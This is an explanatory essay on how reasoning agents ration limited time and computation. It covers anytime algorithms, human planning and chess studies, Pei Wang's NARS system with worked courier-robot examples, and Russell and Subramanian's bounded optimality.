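Deadlines complicate the order of work. If the robot has to leave in 10 minutes but can keep tracing the parcel as it drives, route planning is useless once it leaves. Dean and Boddy's procedure works backwards from the last deadline. It assigns the final 20 minutes to tracing the parcel, then divides the first 10 minutes slice by slice, which again gives route planning 7.3 minutes. When a new task arrives, the robot reschedules.

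Dean and Boddy have to assume that switching between tasks adds almost no overhead, that drawing up the schedule takes negligible time, and that the total value is the sum of the values of the separate answers. The last assumption is the most restrictive, and they say that relaxing it is "problematic". It fails for the robot's errands, because a good route depends on when the pharmacy closes. The method also relies on diminishing returns. If a procedure produces nothing until it has run for 20 minutes, its first slice of time gains nothing, and a rule that compares slices will never start it. The one-step rule failed on the hill road for the same reason.

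### How people ration their thinking

It is hard to test whether people think this way, because nobody can see which options they consider. To make planning visible, one team of psychologists used a game in which participants moved a spider three steps through a web to collect as many points as possible. Each of 16 places in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could reveal a place by clicking on it, and each click stood for a step of planning. They had to wait three seconds for each click, and could click only next to the start or a place they had already revealed.

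The researchers then computed the optimal strategy, the one that earns the most points on average after subtracting those spent on clicks. This was a much bigger problem than the game itself, whose web had eight routes. The strategy had to specify where to click, or whether to stop, for each of more than four billion possible patterns of revealed and hidden points.

The 95 participants in the first experiment came close to the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, earning 0.92 points a round less than that score and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They explored the most promising route 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the optimal strategy, depending on how many points were deducted per click. The optimal strategy best described 45 people's clicks. A simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route,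 which was nearly as good in this game, best described another 41.

Participants' stopping decisions allow the most direct comparison with Simon's satisficing. A pure satisficer would stop after finding a route worth, say, 15 points, regardless of the other routes. The optimal strategy depends mainly on how far the best route is ahead of the second best, since a large lead means that another click is unlikely to change the choice. Participants considered both the best route's value and its lead. They gave the lead more weight than the value, but much less weight than the optimal strategy gives it.

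In a second experiment, with nearly 300 people, the researchers moved the largest gains and losses to the start of each route, to the end, or anywhere along it. People changed the order of their search to match. In a third experiment, people could click anywhere, but they still tended to work forwards from the spider, even where this had no advantage. The researchers also used each person's clicks to estimate how heavily that person weighed the burden of a click against possible gains. The experiments therefore show that people searched sensibly given the weight they seemed to put on a click, but not that this weight was right.

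In timed online chess, thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later ones. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, compared players' thinking times with the benefit of thinking in each position, using 12.5 million games from 2019 on Lichess, a free chess website. They measured the benefit as the difference in the chance of winning between the move a chess engine picked after a very shallow search and the move it picked after a search 15 levels deep. Players thought for longer where this difference was larger, and the relationship was stronger among better players.

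Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, added the effect of the clock, using two positions that came up often in games played in 2022 and 2023. In the first, deeper search did not change the best move, while in the second it raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. They collected 12,384 moves from the first position and 12,786 from the second, in games that gave each player from one minute to 15 minutes or more.

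Players with more time thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much steeper where thinking could help. The extra time led to better moves only in that position, and the improvement soon levelled off. Weaker players gained most, as stronger ones already found good moves in the fastest games. One would expect these results if people weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, but the evidence comes from only two positions. The engine's benefit from a deep search may also differ from a person's.

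Neither chess study shows that players get the balance exactly right. An economist who tested this on millions of Lichess moves found that players adjusted their attention less than a fully rational player would. When the benefits and drawbacks of thinking change, people seem to adjust in the right direction, but by too little.

### Where the forecasts come from

All these methods need a forecast of what the next computation will achieve, because without one an agent can't judge whether the computation is worth the time it takes. Forecasting is difficult because an agent usually runs a computation to find out something it doesn't know. Horvitz's medical system relies on a doctor to describe how much harm a delay would do, and on stored knowledge of how fast each method improves. Dean and Boddy's robot needs a performance profile for every procedure. If the forecast is wrong, the calculated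 stopping time can be precise but too early or too late.

One reply is that agents can learn forecasts from experience. Boddy and Dean did this for the courier by recording how its planner performed, and the Othello program used statistics from earlier positions. Russell expected exact formulas to be rare outside games, and suggested measuring how much each type of computation had improved past decisions. The agent still has to know which past cases resemble the present one. Russell thought the only way for people to learn which features matter was to work through cases in detail, as he had for Othello. *Learning to select computations* goes further and has the agent learn how to choose its computations, because no accurate method of calculating the best choice works on large problems.

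The other reply is to correct the forecast while the procedure is running. Suppose the planner that should stop after 16 seconds has easy errands today, so that quality follows 1 − e^(−t/2). A robot that keeps to its schedule gets an almost perfect route but scores 0.68 after the deduction for 16 seconds of planning. A robot that checks its progress every second, and stops when the last second gained less than 0.02, finishes after 7 seconds and scores 0.83, almost as much as if it had known the right curve from the start.

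Checking progress works less well when progress comes in jumps. A planner may find no improvement for 10 seconds and then discover a much shorter route, which a robot that stops as soon as progress stalls will miss. The robot may also be unable to tell how much improvement is still possible. It can see that its tour has shrunk from 14 kilometres to 13, but not whether the shortest possible tour is 12.9 kilometres or 9.

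The agent should also count the time it spends forecasting and checking. Horvitz says in a footnote that designers will have to cap the effort spent on deciding how to decide, or the analysis will never end. For a familiar type of task, someone can do most of this work in advance and store the result as a curve or a simple rule. A new type of task has no past runs to measure, so the first time the robot meets a smudged label, it has to guess how quickly it will make progress, and the best division of its half-hour depends on that guess.

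## Sharing resources among tasks that are never finished

When the courier robot first encounters a smudged label, it has no past runs to use in forecasting its progress. Pei Wang designed NARS, a reasoning program that runs on an ordinary computer, on the assumption that a system is usually in this position. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) describes the essence of intelligence as adapting to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Users give NARS information, questions and goals in a formal language, and it works on all of them in small steps, with no set point at which any of them is done.

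### What "insufficient" means

Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, breaks the assumption into three conditions:

- **Finite.** The system has a fixed capacity for processing and storing information.
- **Real-time.** Every task comes with some time pressure, and new tasks can arrive while the system is busy with old ones.
- **Open.** The system accepts any information or question that its language can express, including information that contradicts what it already believes.

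A reasoning system with limited knowledge and resources has to guess when it doesn't know enough to answer a question, and revise its conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. It also has to answer most questions without consulting everything relevant, and to forget things that might have been useful later.

Limited resources can still be sufficient, as they are for conventional software. Wang thinks many AI programs rely on having sufficient resources without their designers noticing. A step that checks every stored fact works in a laboratory with a few hundred facts but fails in the real world with millions. NARS never takes such a step, even when it knows so little that it could. Wang therefore expects its performance to decline gradually, not collapse, as its knowledge grows. *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) also argues that minor revisions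 of traditional models cannot produce a design for these conditions.

This approach is less reliable than an exhaustive search when resources are plentiful. Suppose that ten beliefs are relevant to a question, only one of them answers it, and the system picks one of the ten at random at each step. After ten steps, there is a 35% chance that it has missed the useful belief, while a program that went through them in order would be certain to find it. Wang accepts that a fixed algorithm is better whenever the system has one and has enough resources to run it.

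### Measuring evidence

Because new evidence can always arrive, NARS doesn't treat any statement about the world as simply true or false. It attaches two numbers to each one. If w is the total amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1. Confidence is the ratio of the evidence so far to the evidence the system would have after k more observations. *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2009) gives the example of a statement that was true in three out of four tests. Its frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and its confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. With k = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99, but no finite number gives 1.

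Confidence measures how stable a frequency estimate is, not how likely the statement is to be true. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) compares a coin that has landed five times on each side with one that has landed 50 times on each side. Both have a frequency of 0.5, but the confidence is 0.91 for the first coin and 0.99 for the second. The extra tosses don't make the next toss easier to predict.

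When NARS needs a single number, it uses the expectation:

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

This value is 0.5 with no evidence and moves towards the frequency as evidence builds up. It is 0.7 for the statement that passed three of its four tests.

### One working cycle

NARS files its tasks and beliefs under concepts, such as "clinic" or "the smudged parcel". Almost every inference combines a task and a belief that share a term, so the system needs to search only one concept at a time.

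Suppose the courier robot runs on NARS. It has delivered nine parcels in green wrapping, all to the clinic. The smudged parcel is also green, and someone asks whether it is for the clinic. One cycle could go like this:

1. The system moves newly arrived tasks into the concepts they mention.
2. It picks a concept, with a chance proportional to the concept's priority. If "the smudged parcel" has a priority of 0.5 and the priorities of all concepts add up to 10, the chance is 5%.
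3. It picks a task from that concept in the same way. Say that the question about the clinic has half of the total priority there, and so a 50% chance.
4. It picks a belief, again by priority. Say that "the smudged parcel is green" also has a 50% chance.
5. It applies whichever inference rule fits the pair. Here the result is a new question: do green parcels go to the clinic?
6. It adjusts the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief in light of the result, and puts all three back.
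7. It stores the new question as a task in its own right. If it had found a better answer to a user's question than its previous best, it would also report that answer.

The chance of this combination is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%, so it should come up about once in 80 cycles. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) sets a target of around a millisecond per inference, which would make the average wait less than a tenth of a second.

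In a later cycle, the system may match the new question with its belief about the nine deliveries, which has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. A belief that answers a question gains priority, so the system is likely to use it again soon. If the system is also 0.9 confident that the smudged parcel is green, it can conclude that the parcel is for the clinic with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Nobody gave the robot a procedure for smudged labels. Each step followed a fixed algorithm, but the sequence of steps depended on the beliefs the system happened to have and pick.

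### How far a task has got

NARS gives each task an achieving level, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the system has accomplished it. Wang and colleagues define it separately for four types of task:

| Type of task | Example | What the achieving level measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment (information to absorb) | The pharmacy closes at five | How far the system already knew this |
| Goal | The parcel is at the clinic | How far this is already the case |
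| Question | Do green parcels go to the clinic? | The confidence of the best answer so far |
| Query (a question about what the system wants) | Is a delivery today desirable? | The confidence of the best answer so far |

For questions and queries that ask the system to fill a gap, such as "Where do green parcels go?", the level is instead the best answer's expectation.

The formula for judgments and goals appears to be reversed. Wang and colleagues set the level at |e − e′|, where e is the expectation of the task and e′ is that of the matching belief. If the robot already expects the pharmacy to close at five and hears the same thing again, the formula gives 0, although by their description the level should be high. Using 1 − |e − e′| would fit the description.

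For questions, the achieving level has a simple effect on how the system spends its time. When the system finds an answer, it multiplies the question's priority by 1 − h, where h is the achieving level. Suppose someone asks the robot directly whether green parcels go to the clinic, and the question has a priority of 0.8. The nine deliveries give a confidence of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the priority falls to

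0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08

If the system's other tasks had priorities adding up to 0.8, the question's share of the time would drop from half to about an eleventh. An answer never reduces the priority of a yes-or-no question to zero, because the answer's confidence can't reach 1. So if a tenth green parcel goes to the school, the system can still return to the question and report a revised answer.

The size of the cut in priority depends on the amount of evidence, not on how useful the answer is. If five of the nine parcels had gone to the clinic and four elsewhere, the confidence would still be 0.9 and the priority would still fall to 0.08, even though the answer would barely help the robot decide where to take the next one.

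### How tasks compete for time

A task's priority determines its share of the system's time relative to other tasks. A task with a priority of 0.8 gets twice as many steps as one with 0.4, but neither number determines when its task will end. If there is only one task, it gets all the time, whatever its priority.

If priorities never changed, old tasks would pile up and newer ones would get less and less time. NARS also gives each task a durability, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the task's priority by this number in each period. A user can mark a task as urgent but short-lived by giving it a high priority and a low durability, or do the reverse for a task that can wait but should get attention for a long time.

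Suppose the robot has two tasks. Task A, planning its route, is urgent but soon won't matter, so it has a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5. Task B, tracing a parcel, can wait, so it has a priority of 0.4 and a durability of 0.9.

| Periods elapsed | Priority of A | Priority of B | A's share of the time the two receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 38% |
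| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 10% |

In the early version of NARS that Wang describes, a task with initial priority u and durability d has a priority of u × dᵗ after t periods. Adding this up over all future time gives the task's total share:

∫₀^∞ u dᵗ dt = −u / ln d

This is 0.8/0.693 = 1.15 for A and 0.4/0.105 = 3.80 for B. A starts out twice as fast, but B is faster after about 1.2 periods and ends up with more than three times the total.

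These totals are roughly right only if many other tasks are running, which keeps the sum of all priorities roughly steady. If A and B were alone, A would get the equivalent of about 1.9 periods of full-time work. B would get all the remaining time, however low its priority fell, because the machine would have nothing else to do. The totals also depend on neither task finding an answer, since an answer would lower that task's priority.

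The 2020 design adds a third number, quality, which reflects lasting features of an item, such as how simple it is. Priority now decays towards a minimum set by quality instead of towards zero. The old total would be infinite with this minimum, so Wang and colleagues suggest comparing whole budgets with d × (p + q)/2, where p is priority and q is quality. If A and B both have a quality of 0.5, this gives 0.325 for A and 0.405 for B, a much smaller gap than before. They note that this number does not correspond to the time the system spends.

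None of these numbers sets a deadline. If the robot must leave in ten minutes, a low durability makes it likely, but not certain, that most of the planning happens before then. Wang and colleagues argue that no system in these conditions can guarantee that it will meet every deadline.

### How tasks drop out

NARS keeps its concepts, and the links from each concept to its tasks, in fixed-size stores called bags. It takes items out of a bag at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to its priority. If a bag is full, the system removes the item with the lowest priority before adding a new one.

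The system picks items from a bag with a chance proportional to their priority. If the priorities add up to 10, an item with a priority of 0.08 comes up about once in 125 picks. Always picking the item with the highest priority would be simpler, but less important items might then never get a turn, and the system may have misjudged their importance. Asking a question again raises its priority. If someone asks it twice, each time with a priority of 0.4, the system merges the two copies and gives the result a priority of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

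Wang distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In relative forgetting, an item stays in memory but the system rarely looks at it. In absolute forgetting, the system deletes it to make room. Both can happen to a task at any stage. Suppose a bag with room for only two tasks contains the question about green parcels, which the system has answered, and a question it has made no progress on. Their priorities are 0.08 and 0.05. When a new task arrives, the system deletes the unanswered question because it has the lower priority.

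A task leaves NARS because it loses the competition for resources, not because it has met a target. A good answer makes this more likely by lowering the task's priority, but the system may still keep a task that has a good answer or delete one that has none. Simon's house seller stops at the first offer that meets his aspiration level, and Russell and Wefald's Othello program stops when no further computation is worth the time. Both can decide to stop by looking at one task, whereas in NARS the decision also depends on what else has arrived.

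In satisficing, falling aspiration levels draw effort away from hard tasks. NARS addresses this weakness by giving an unanswered question an achieving level of 0, so lack of progress does not lower the question's priority, though ordinary decay still does. The robot could still lose track of a parcel of medicine while busy if the parcel's priority was too low or decayed too fast.

Wang and colleagues describe the system's overall aim as raising a weighted sum of the achieving levels of all its tasks, with more important tasks generally getting further. They do not specify the weights. Current priorities would not work as weights, because a better answer lowers its question's priority. In the green-parcel example, an answer with a confidence of 0.5 would add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the sum, but one with a confidence of 0.9 would add only 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The weights would have to measure something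 more stable, such as how much each task mattered when it arrived.

### Comparison with anytime algorithms

Like the anytime algorithms of the previous section, NARS can give a rough answer quickly, replace it with better ones and stop work on a task after any number of steps. It also aims to raise a weighted sum, much as Dean and Boddy's scheduler tries to maximise the total value of several answers.

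Dean and Boddy's scheduler, however, needs a performance profile for each procedure before it can divide the time. Wang argues that a planner's expectations will often be wrong if most of the information about a task appears only once work has begun. NARS starts with rough priorities and changes them after each step. For the smudged parcel, it would not need to know in advance how quickly the search is likely to progress.

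Wang points out that an anytime algorithm given the same problem and the same number of seconds should give the same answer. But in NARS all tasks share one memory, so they affect each other's results as well as each other's speed. If the robot has just been working on clinic deliveries, beliefs about the clinic have a higher priority, and it may solve the parcel question sooner or by a different route. NARS also keeps intermediate results, and a question it formed while working on another can outlast the original.

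NARS does without forecasts, so it can't benefit from a good one. It has no equivalent of the calculation that divided the robot's half-hour between its route and the parcel. It would have to reach a sensible division through its priorities, and might waste some of the half-hour before it did.

### Unpredictable answers

The most obvious objection is that nobody can predict how good an answer NARS will give or how long it will take. It may answer a question well when it has few other tasks, but spend little time on the same question when it has many. Wang concedes that the approach lacks the predictability, repeatability and reliability of ordinary algorithms, but says it offers flexibility and originality.

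This is mainly because each answer depends on everything the system has been through. The random picks matter less, and a programmer could replace them with a fixed rule that gives the same shares. A single-threaded version would repeat its behaviour exactly if given the same starting memory and a complete record of its experience, and Wang and colleagues want to preserve this repeatability for debugging. An engineer could then replay a mistake and find its cause, but could not easily rule out similar mistakes in future.

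Wang argues that such mistakes are unavoidable for a system that must deal with problems it has no algorithm for, and that the only way to prevent them is to restrict the problems it receives, as the makers of conventional software do. This argument is persuasive if the alternative to NARS is no answer at all, but weaker if there is a rough but dependable method, such as asking the sender of every parcel with an unreadable label. The person running the courier service might well prefer a slower method whose failures are easy to foresee.

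### Hand-chosen formulas

The formulas that set the priorities are also open to objection. To design one, Wang and colleagues list the measurements that should affect the result, express the relationship with "and", "or", "not" and simple arithmetic such as averages, and then extend it to numbers between 0 and 1. They say that no formula is best for every possible future, and that each choice gives the system a different "personality".

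That still allows some choices to be worse than others, such as the rule that multiplies priority by 1 − h. The first observation raises a question's confidence from 0 to 0.5, while the tenth raises it from 0.9 to 0.909, a gain about 55 times smaller. Yet after nine observations the rule has cut the question's priority only to a tenth of its original value. If each step were equally likely to produce an observation, a system trying to raise its achieving levels should move on from well-answered questions faster than the rule allows. Wang could reply that the system doesn't know what the next step will produce, and that a surprising observation may be worth more than its effect on confidence.

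The formulas for confidence matter here as well, since confidence determines how far an answer cuts a question's priority. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival system based on probability theory. For the rule that goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C", Goertzel gives a different NARS formula from the one in Hammer's paper. If both premises have a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, the two versions give these results:

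| Version of the rule | Frequency | Confidence | What remains of a priority of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Goertzel | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The same answer would therefore leave its question with twice as much priority under one version as under the other. Goertzel finds that when background probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often give closely matching values for frequency multiplied by confidence. For this rule, the values match exactly under Goertzel's version of the formula, but under Hammer's the NARS value in this example would be only a quarter of the other system's.

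*Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) criticises the results of these choices more directly, calling the NARS algorithm "very naive" and arguing that the algorithm has trouble weeding out useless inferences and reaching significant conclusions in time. It suggests using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train the system to choose its inferences. Wang and colleagues already let the system learn which beliefs are useful by raising the priority of links that lead to good results, and they expect to revise their formulas after further analysis and testing. But they treat the formulas as a fixed part of the system, apart from some adjustable settings, and experiments are needed to show whether hand-made formulas are good enough.

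### Results so far

Wang says the approach is hard to evaluate because what NARS can do depends on its experience as well as its design. Some of its support comes instead from comparisons with human thinking. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* uses the system to reinterpret findings such as the Linda problem, in which many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists already knew these findings, so explaining them is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

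Most of the measured results come from OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version built for practical use. Hammer, who developed it, compared it with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action works in each situation. Each program ran ten times on each test, for 10,000 steps per run.

| Test | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
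| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop button | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The difference in Pong is large because Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what happens next. In Pong the bat keeps moving until the player stops it, so the outcome also depends on earlier actions. Q-learning never learned to use the stop button, while ONA learned to use it in seven of its ten runs. When Hammer removed the button, the difference almost vanished. The grid result is less clear, because Hammer's text says Q-learning is slightly ahead at the end, while the figures show ONA ahead.

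Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, ran the two programs on seven harder tasks, ten times each for 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and flying a bird between pipes. ONA did better on the other four tasks, all versions of a game about crossing a frozen lake. In the slippery versions, the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. ONA learned to cross, but Q-learning did not do so reliably. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson acknowledge that different settings might have helped Q-learning.

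In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues tested how well five programs cope with change. Each program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, relearned the task with left and right swapped, and then returned to the original controls. They conclude that only ONA performed about as well at the end as at the start. But they ran ONA only five times, against 30 for most of the others, and gave it a coarser description of the cart and an extra option to do nothing. They also report that Q-learning and a neural-network version of it reached the target faster after each swap, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that only ONA recovered.

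These studies show that a program built on Wang's logic can learn simple tasks about as well as a basic reinforcement learner, and sometimes better when the environment is unpredictable. They are much weaker evidence for his way of sharing resources. Hammer gave each program a single fixed objective and left competing goals to later work. ONA also replaces Wang's bag and its random picks with a fixed-size list ranked by priority. To test the central idea, researchers would have to give NARS more tasks than it could handle and compare its results with those of a simpler scheme, such as equal time for every task.

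More recent work has other aims. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) adds a way for NARS to represent events it should prevent, and tests it on a minimal system with four small cases about pressing a light. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, built a set of 1,000 logic problems in everyday English, with translations that ONA can run. Each problem takes one to nine reasoning steps, and its answer is true, false or uncertain. Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly, so the set can't be used to measure how often ONA is right. ONA ran for 20 cycles on each problem before it had to answer, and they note that a different number might have changed how often it answered "uncertain".

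## Whether there is a best way to spend limited resources

Gabriel and Wang let ONA run for 20 cycles on each problem. Choosing that number well takes some thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give the choice. A system that always had to decide how long to think before thinking would therefore never start.

### The regress

Economists ran into a regress when they tried to explain imperfect choices. One explanation is that finding the best action takes too much effort, so people use a rough method instead. But if people can't find the best action, it seems odd to assume that they can find the best rough method.

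Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes a choice between $100 and an option that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Someone who can't tell whether the number is prime could also try to work it out on a calculator or buy a book of algorithms. They may be equally unsure whether the calculator can handle a number that long, and each way of finding out is a further option.

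Lipman asks whether the list of options is ever complete, meaning that it includes every way of resolving doubts about the items already on it. He proves that a complete list exists if no single computation can resolve too many doubts. Adding one level at a time usually isn't enough, even if it continues forever, because a procedure that uses a computation from level one, then one from level two, and so on belongs to no particular level. Lipman therefore continues the levels using transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond all the whole numbers.

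Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the person picks whichever item looks best. This partly answers Savage, who suspected that a theory including the effort of thinking would end in paradox. But the economist draws up the list, not the person choosing, who may be badly wrong about the options. The result shows that economists can use the idea of an optimal method without contradiction, but it doesn't help the courier robot find one.

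In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) discusses the regress and a second puzzle. Someone booking a hotel for a conference looks for a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and takes the first one that qualifies. This is sensible, but it could mean turning down an excellent $100 room six miles away and then paying nearly $150 for a mediocre one. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, the rational thing to do is to be irrational. Thorstad wants to avoid that conclusion and compares three ways to resolve both puzzles.

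One option is to call an action rational whenever a rational procedure led to it, as Simon did, which makes the hotel booking rational. Lipman's approach extends this to every level, because the best item on the complete list determines how much to deliberate as well as what to do. Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. It may be sensible not to double-check every sum that looks easy, but the reasoning that led to 10 cents was still faulty.

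Another way out is to count any good enough action as rational. Thorstad's counterexample, from the philosopher Michael Slote, is of a home-seller who turns down a higher price that would involve no extra delay or risk. Settling for good enough doesn't stop the regress either, because a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and can deliberate about where to set it.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by whether the choice made there was the best available. On this view, the traveller chose the wrong room but used the right method to choose it. Each level of the regress is then a well-defined problem, and people face only the first few because they can't usefully deliberate about the rest. They may rely on a feeling, such as the sense that a sum was suspiciously easy, to decide whether to think further.

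This gives sensible answers for the hotel and the bat and ball. It is less useful to someone building a robot, who needs to find the best method as well as recognise it. Icard draws a similar distinction, treating optimality as an outside assessment that the agent itself need not try to calculate. Sometimes an outside assessor would conclude that the agent should not deliberate at all.

### The best program for a machine

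A designer can't directly choose a robot's actions, or its thoughts on a particular occasion, but can choose its program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore apply the idea of optimality to programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environments:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

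V(l, M, **E**) = p(E₁)V(l, M, E₁) + p(E₂)V(l, M, E₂) + …

- M is the machine, with its fixed speed and memory.
- **E** is a set of environments E₁, E₂ and so on, and p(E₁) is the probability that the machine will face E₁.
- V(l, M, E₁) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E₁.
- Argmax picks out the program that makes V largest.

The ideal agent also maximises expected utility, but over all conceivable ways of responding to what it observes, including ones that no program could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

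This definition deals with the regress inside the machine without a separate rule for how much time to spend on deciding. If a program spends a second deciding how long to think, that second passes in the environment and V already reflects it. The designer still has to find the best program, which Icard notes is often as hard as the original task.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian work out the answer for the mail-sorting machine from the first section. It has several neural networks that can read a postcode, and the more accurate ones take longer. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a missorted one 0, and a letter in the reject bin something in between. The machine runs its networks in a fixed order. If the next letter arrives, the machine has to act at once, using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

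They prove that the best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

- **Known deadline.** Run the most accurate network that can finish in time, and nothing else.
- **Fixed loss per second.** Run the one network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the loss for the time it takes.
- **Unpredictable deadline.** Run a sequence of networks in order of increasing accuracy. Sometimes the best sequence contains only one.

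Suppose there are two networks. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 40% of the time, while the slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time. If a letter counts as 0 when no network has finished, the expected values are:

| Program | Deadline at 5 seconds | 0.05 lost per second | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
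| Slow network only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In the last column, the machine runs both networks. It has a rough answer if the deadline falls between 1 and 6 seconds, and a good one if it falls later. If the deadline is known to be 5 seconds, the same program wastes the first second and the slow network doesn't finish.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 networks. A sequence that runs networks in order of accuracy is determined by which networks it includes, so there are about a trillion such sequences. Dynamic programming finds the best one in roughly a million steps. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

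The simulation assumed a formula for accuracy, so a real sorter might gain more or less. The proof covers only sequences of the networks provided, so some other program might use the same chip better. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

### Allowing for a faster machine

For this reason they also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. It ignores constant factors, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. Program l has the property if there is some number k such that, for every other program l′ and every sufficiently complex class of environments,

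V*(l, kM) ≥ V*(l′, M)

Here V* is the program's value in the worst environment of a given complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. If k is 3, the program on a machine three times as fast does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because extra time would not change the rate at which letters arrive.

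With this allowance, one program can handle unknown deadlines. Russell and Subramanian use a schedule from earlier work by Russell and Zilberstein. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best programs for 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and so on. When the deadline arrives, it uses the best answer so far.

To match the best program for a deadline, the schedule needs a machine at most four times as fast. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 9 seconds. The program for 16 seconds is at least as good as any program for 9 seconds, so the schedule matches the best 9-second program after its 16-second run. By then it has used 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, or 3.4 times the deadline.

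In general, let T be the deadline and 2ʲ the first power of two that is at least T. Then 2ʲ is less than 2T, because the previous power of two was less than T. All the runs up to and including that one take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʲ = 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1 < 4T

A machine four times as fast therefore completes the runs before T. The factor needed gets close to 4 when the deadline falls just after a power of two. For example, with a deadline of 1,025 seconds, the runs take 4,095 seconds on the original machine.

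With the two networks in the table, the schedule runs the quick network three times and then the slow one. On the original machine, the slow network finishes after 8 seconds instead of 6, and the expected value for the unpredictable deadline is 0.44 instead of 0.52. On a machine four times as fast, the slow network finishes after 2 seconds.

The schedule is harder to apply when there is a fixed loss per second, because there is no deadline at which to stop. Russell and Subramanian have to add an aspiration level, as in Simon's model, and the right level depends on the size of that loss. Although the schedule removes the need to predict the deadline, someone must still know how good each network is and what kinds of letters will arrive.

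### Whether an open system can have an optimal strategy

Wang and colleagues deny that a system like NARS can have an optimal strategy. They argue that different strategies suit different situations, and that future situations are unknown "even in a statistical sense". This means that nobody can fill in the probabilities p(E₁), p(E₂) and so on in Russell and Subramanian's formula. Without them, the formula can't rank the slow network against the sequence of both networks, since each option is better in some columns of the table.

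This leaves several strategies that Wang and colleagues would call reasonable, though they don't say how to tell whether a strategy is reasonable. A designer can still rule out some programs without any probabilities. For example, running the slow network first and then the quick one is never better than running the slow one alone, and it is worse whenever taking longer is a disadvantage.

A designer can reply that the probabilities need not be established facts about the future. Engineers at a courier company can use records of past deliveries to list likely situations and choose the program that does best across them. They can also do without probabilities and look for a program that does well in every situation on the list. The doubling schedule does this for deadlines. It requires no assumptions about when they will come and still needs only four times the speed.

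Wang answers that an open system has no such list, because it may meet kinds of task that its designers never thought of. Listing every possible environment wouldn't help, because for any program there are environments in which nothing it does has any value, so all programs would tie in the worst case. The doubling schedule avoids this only because everything except the deadline is already known.

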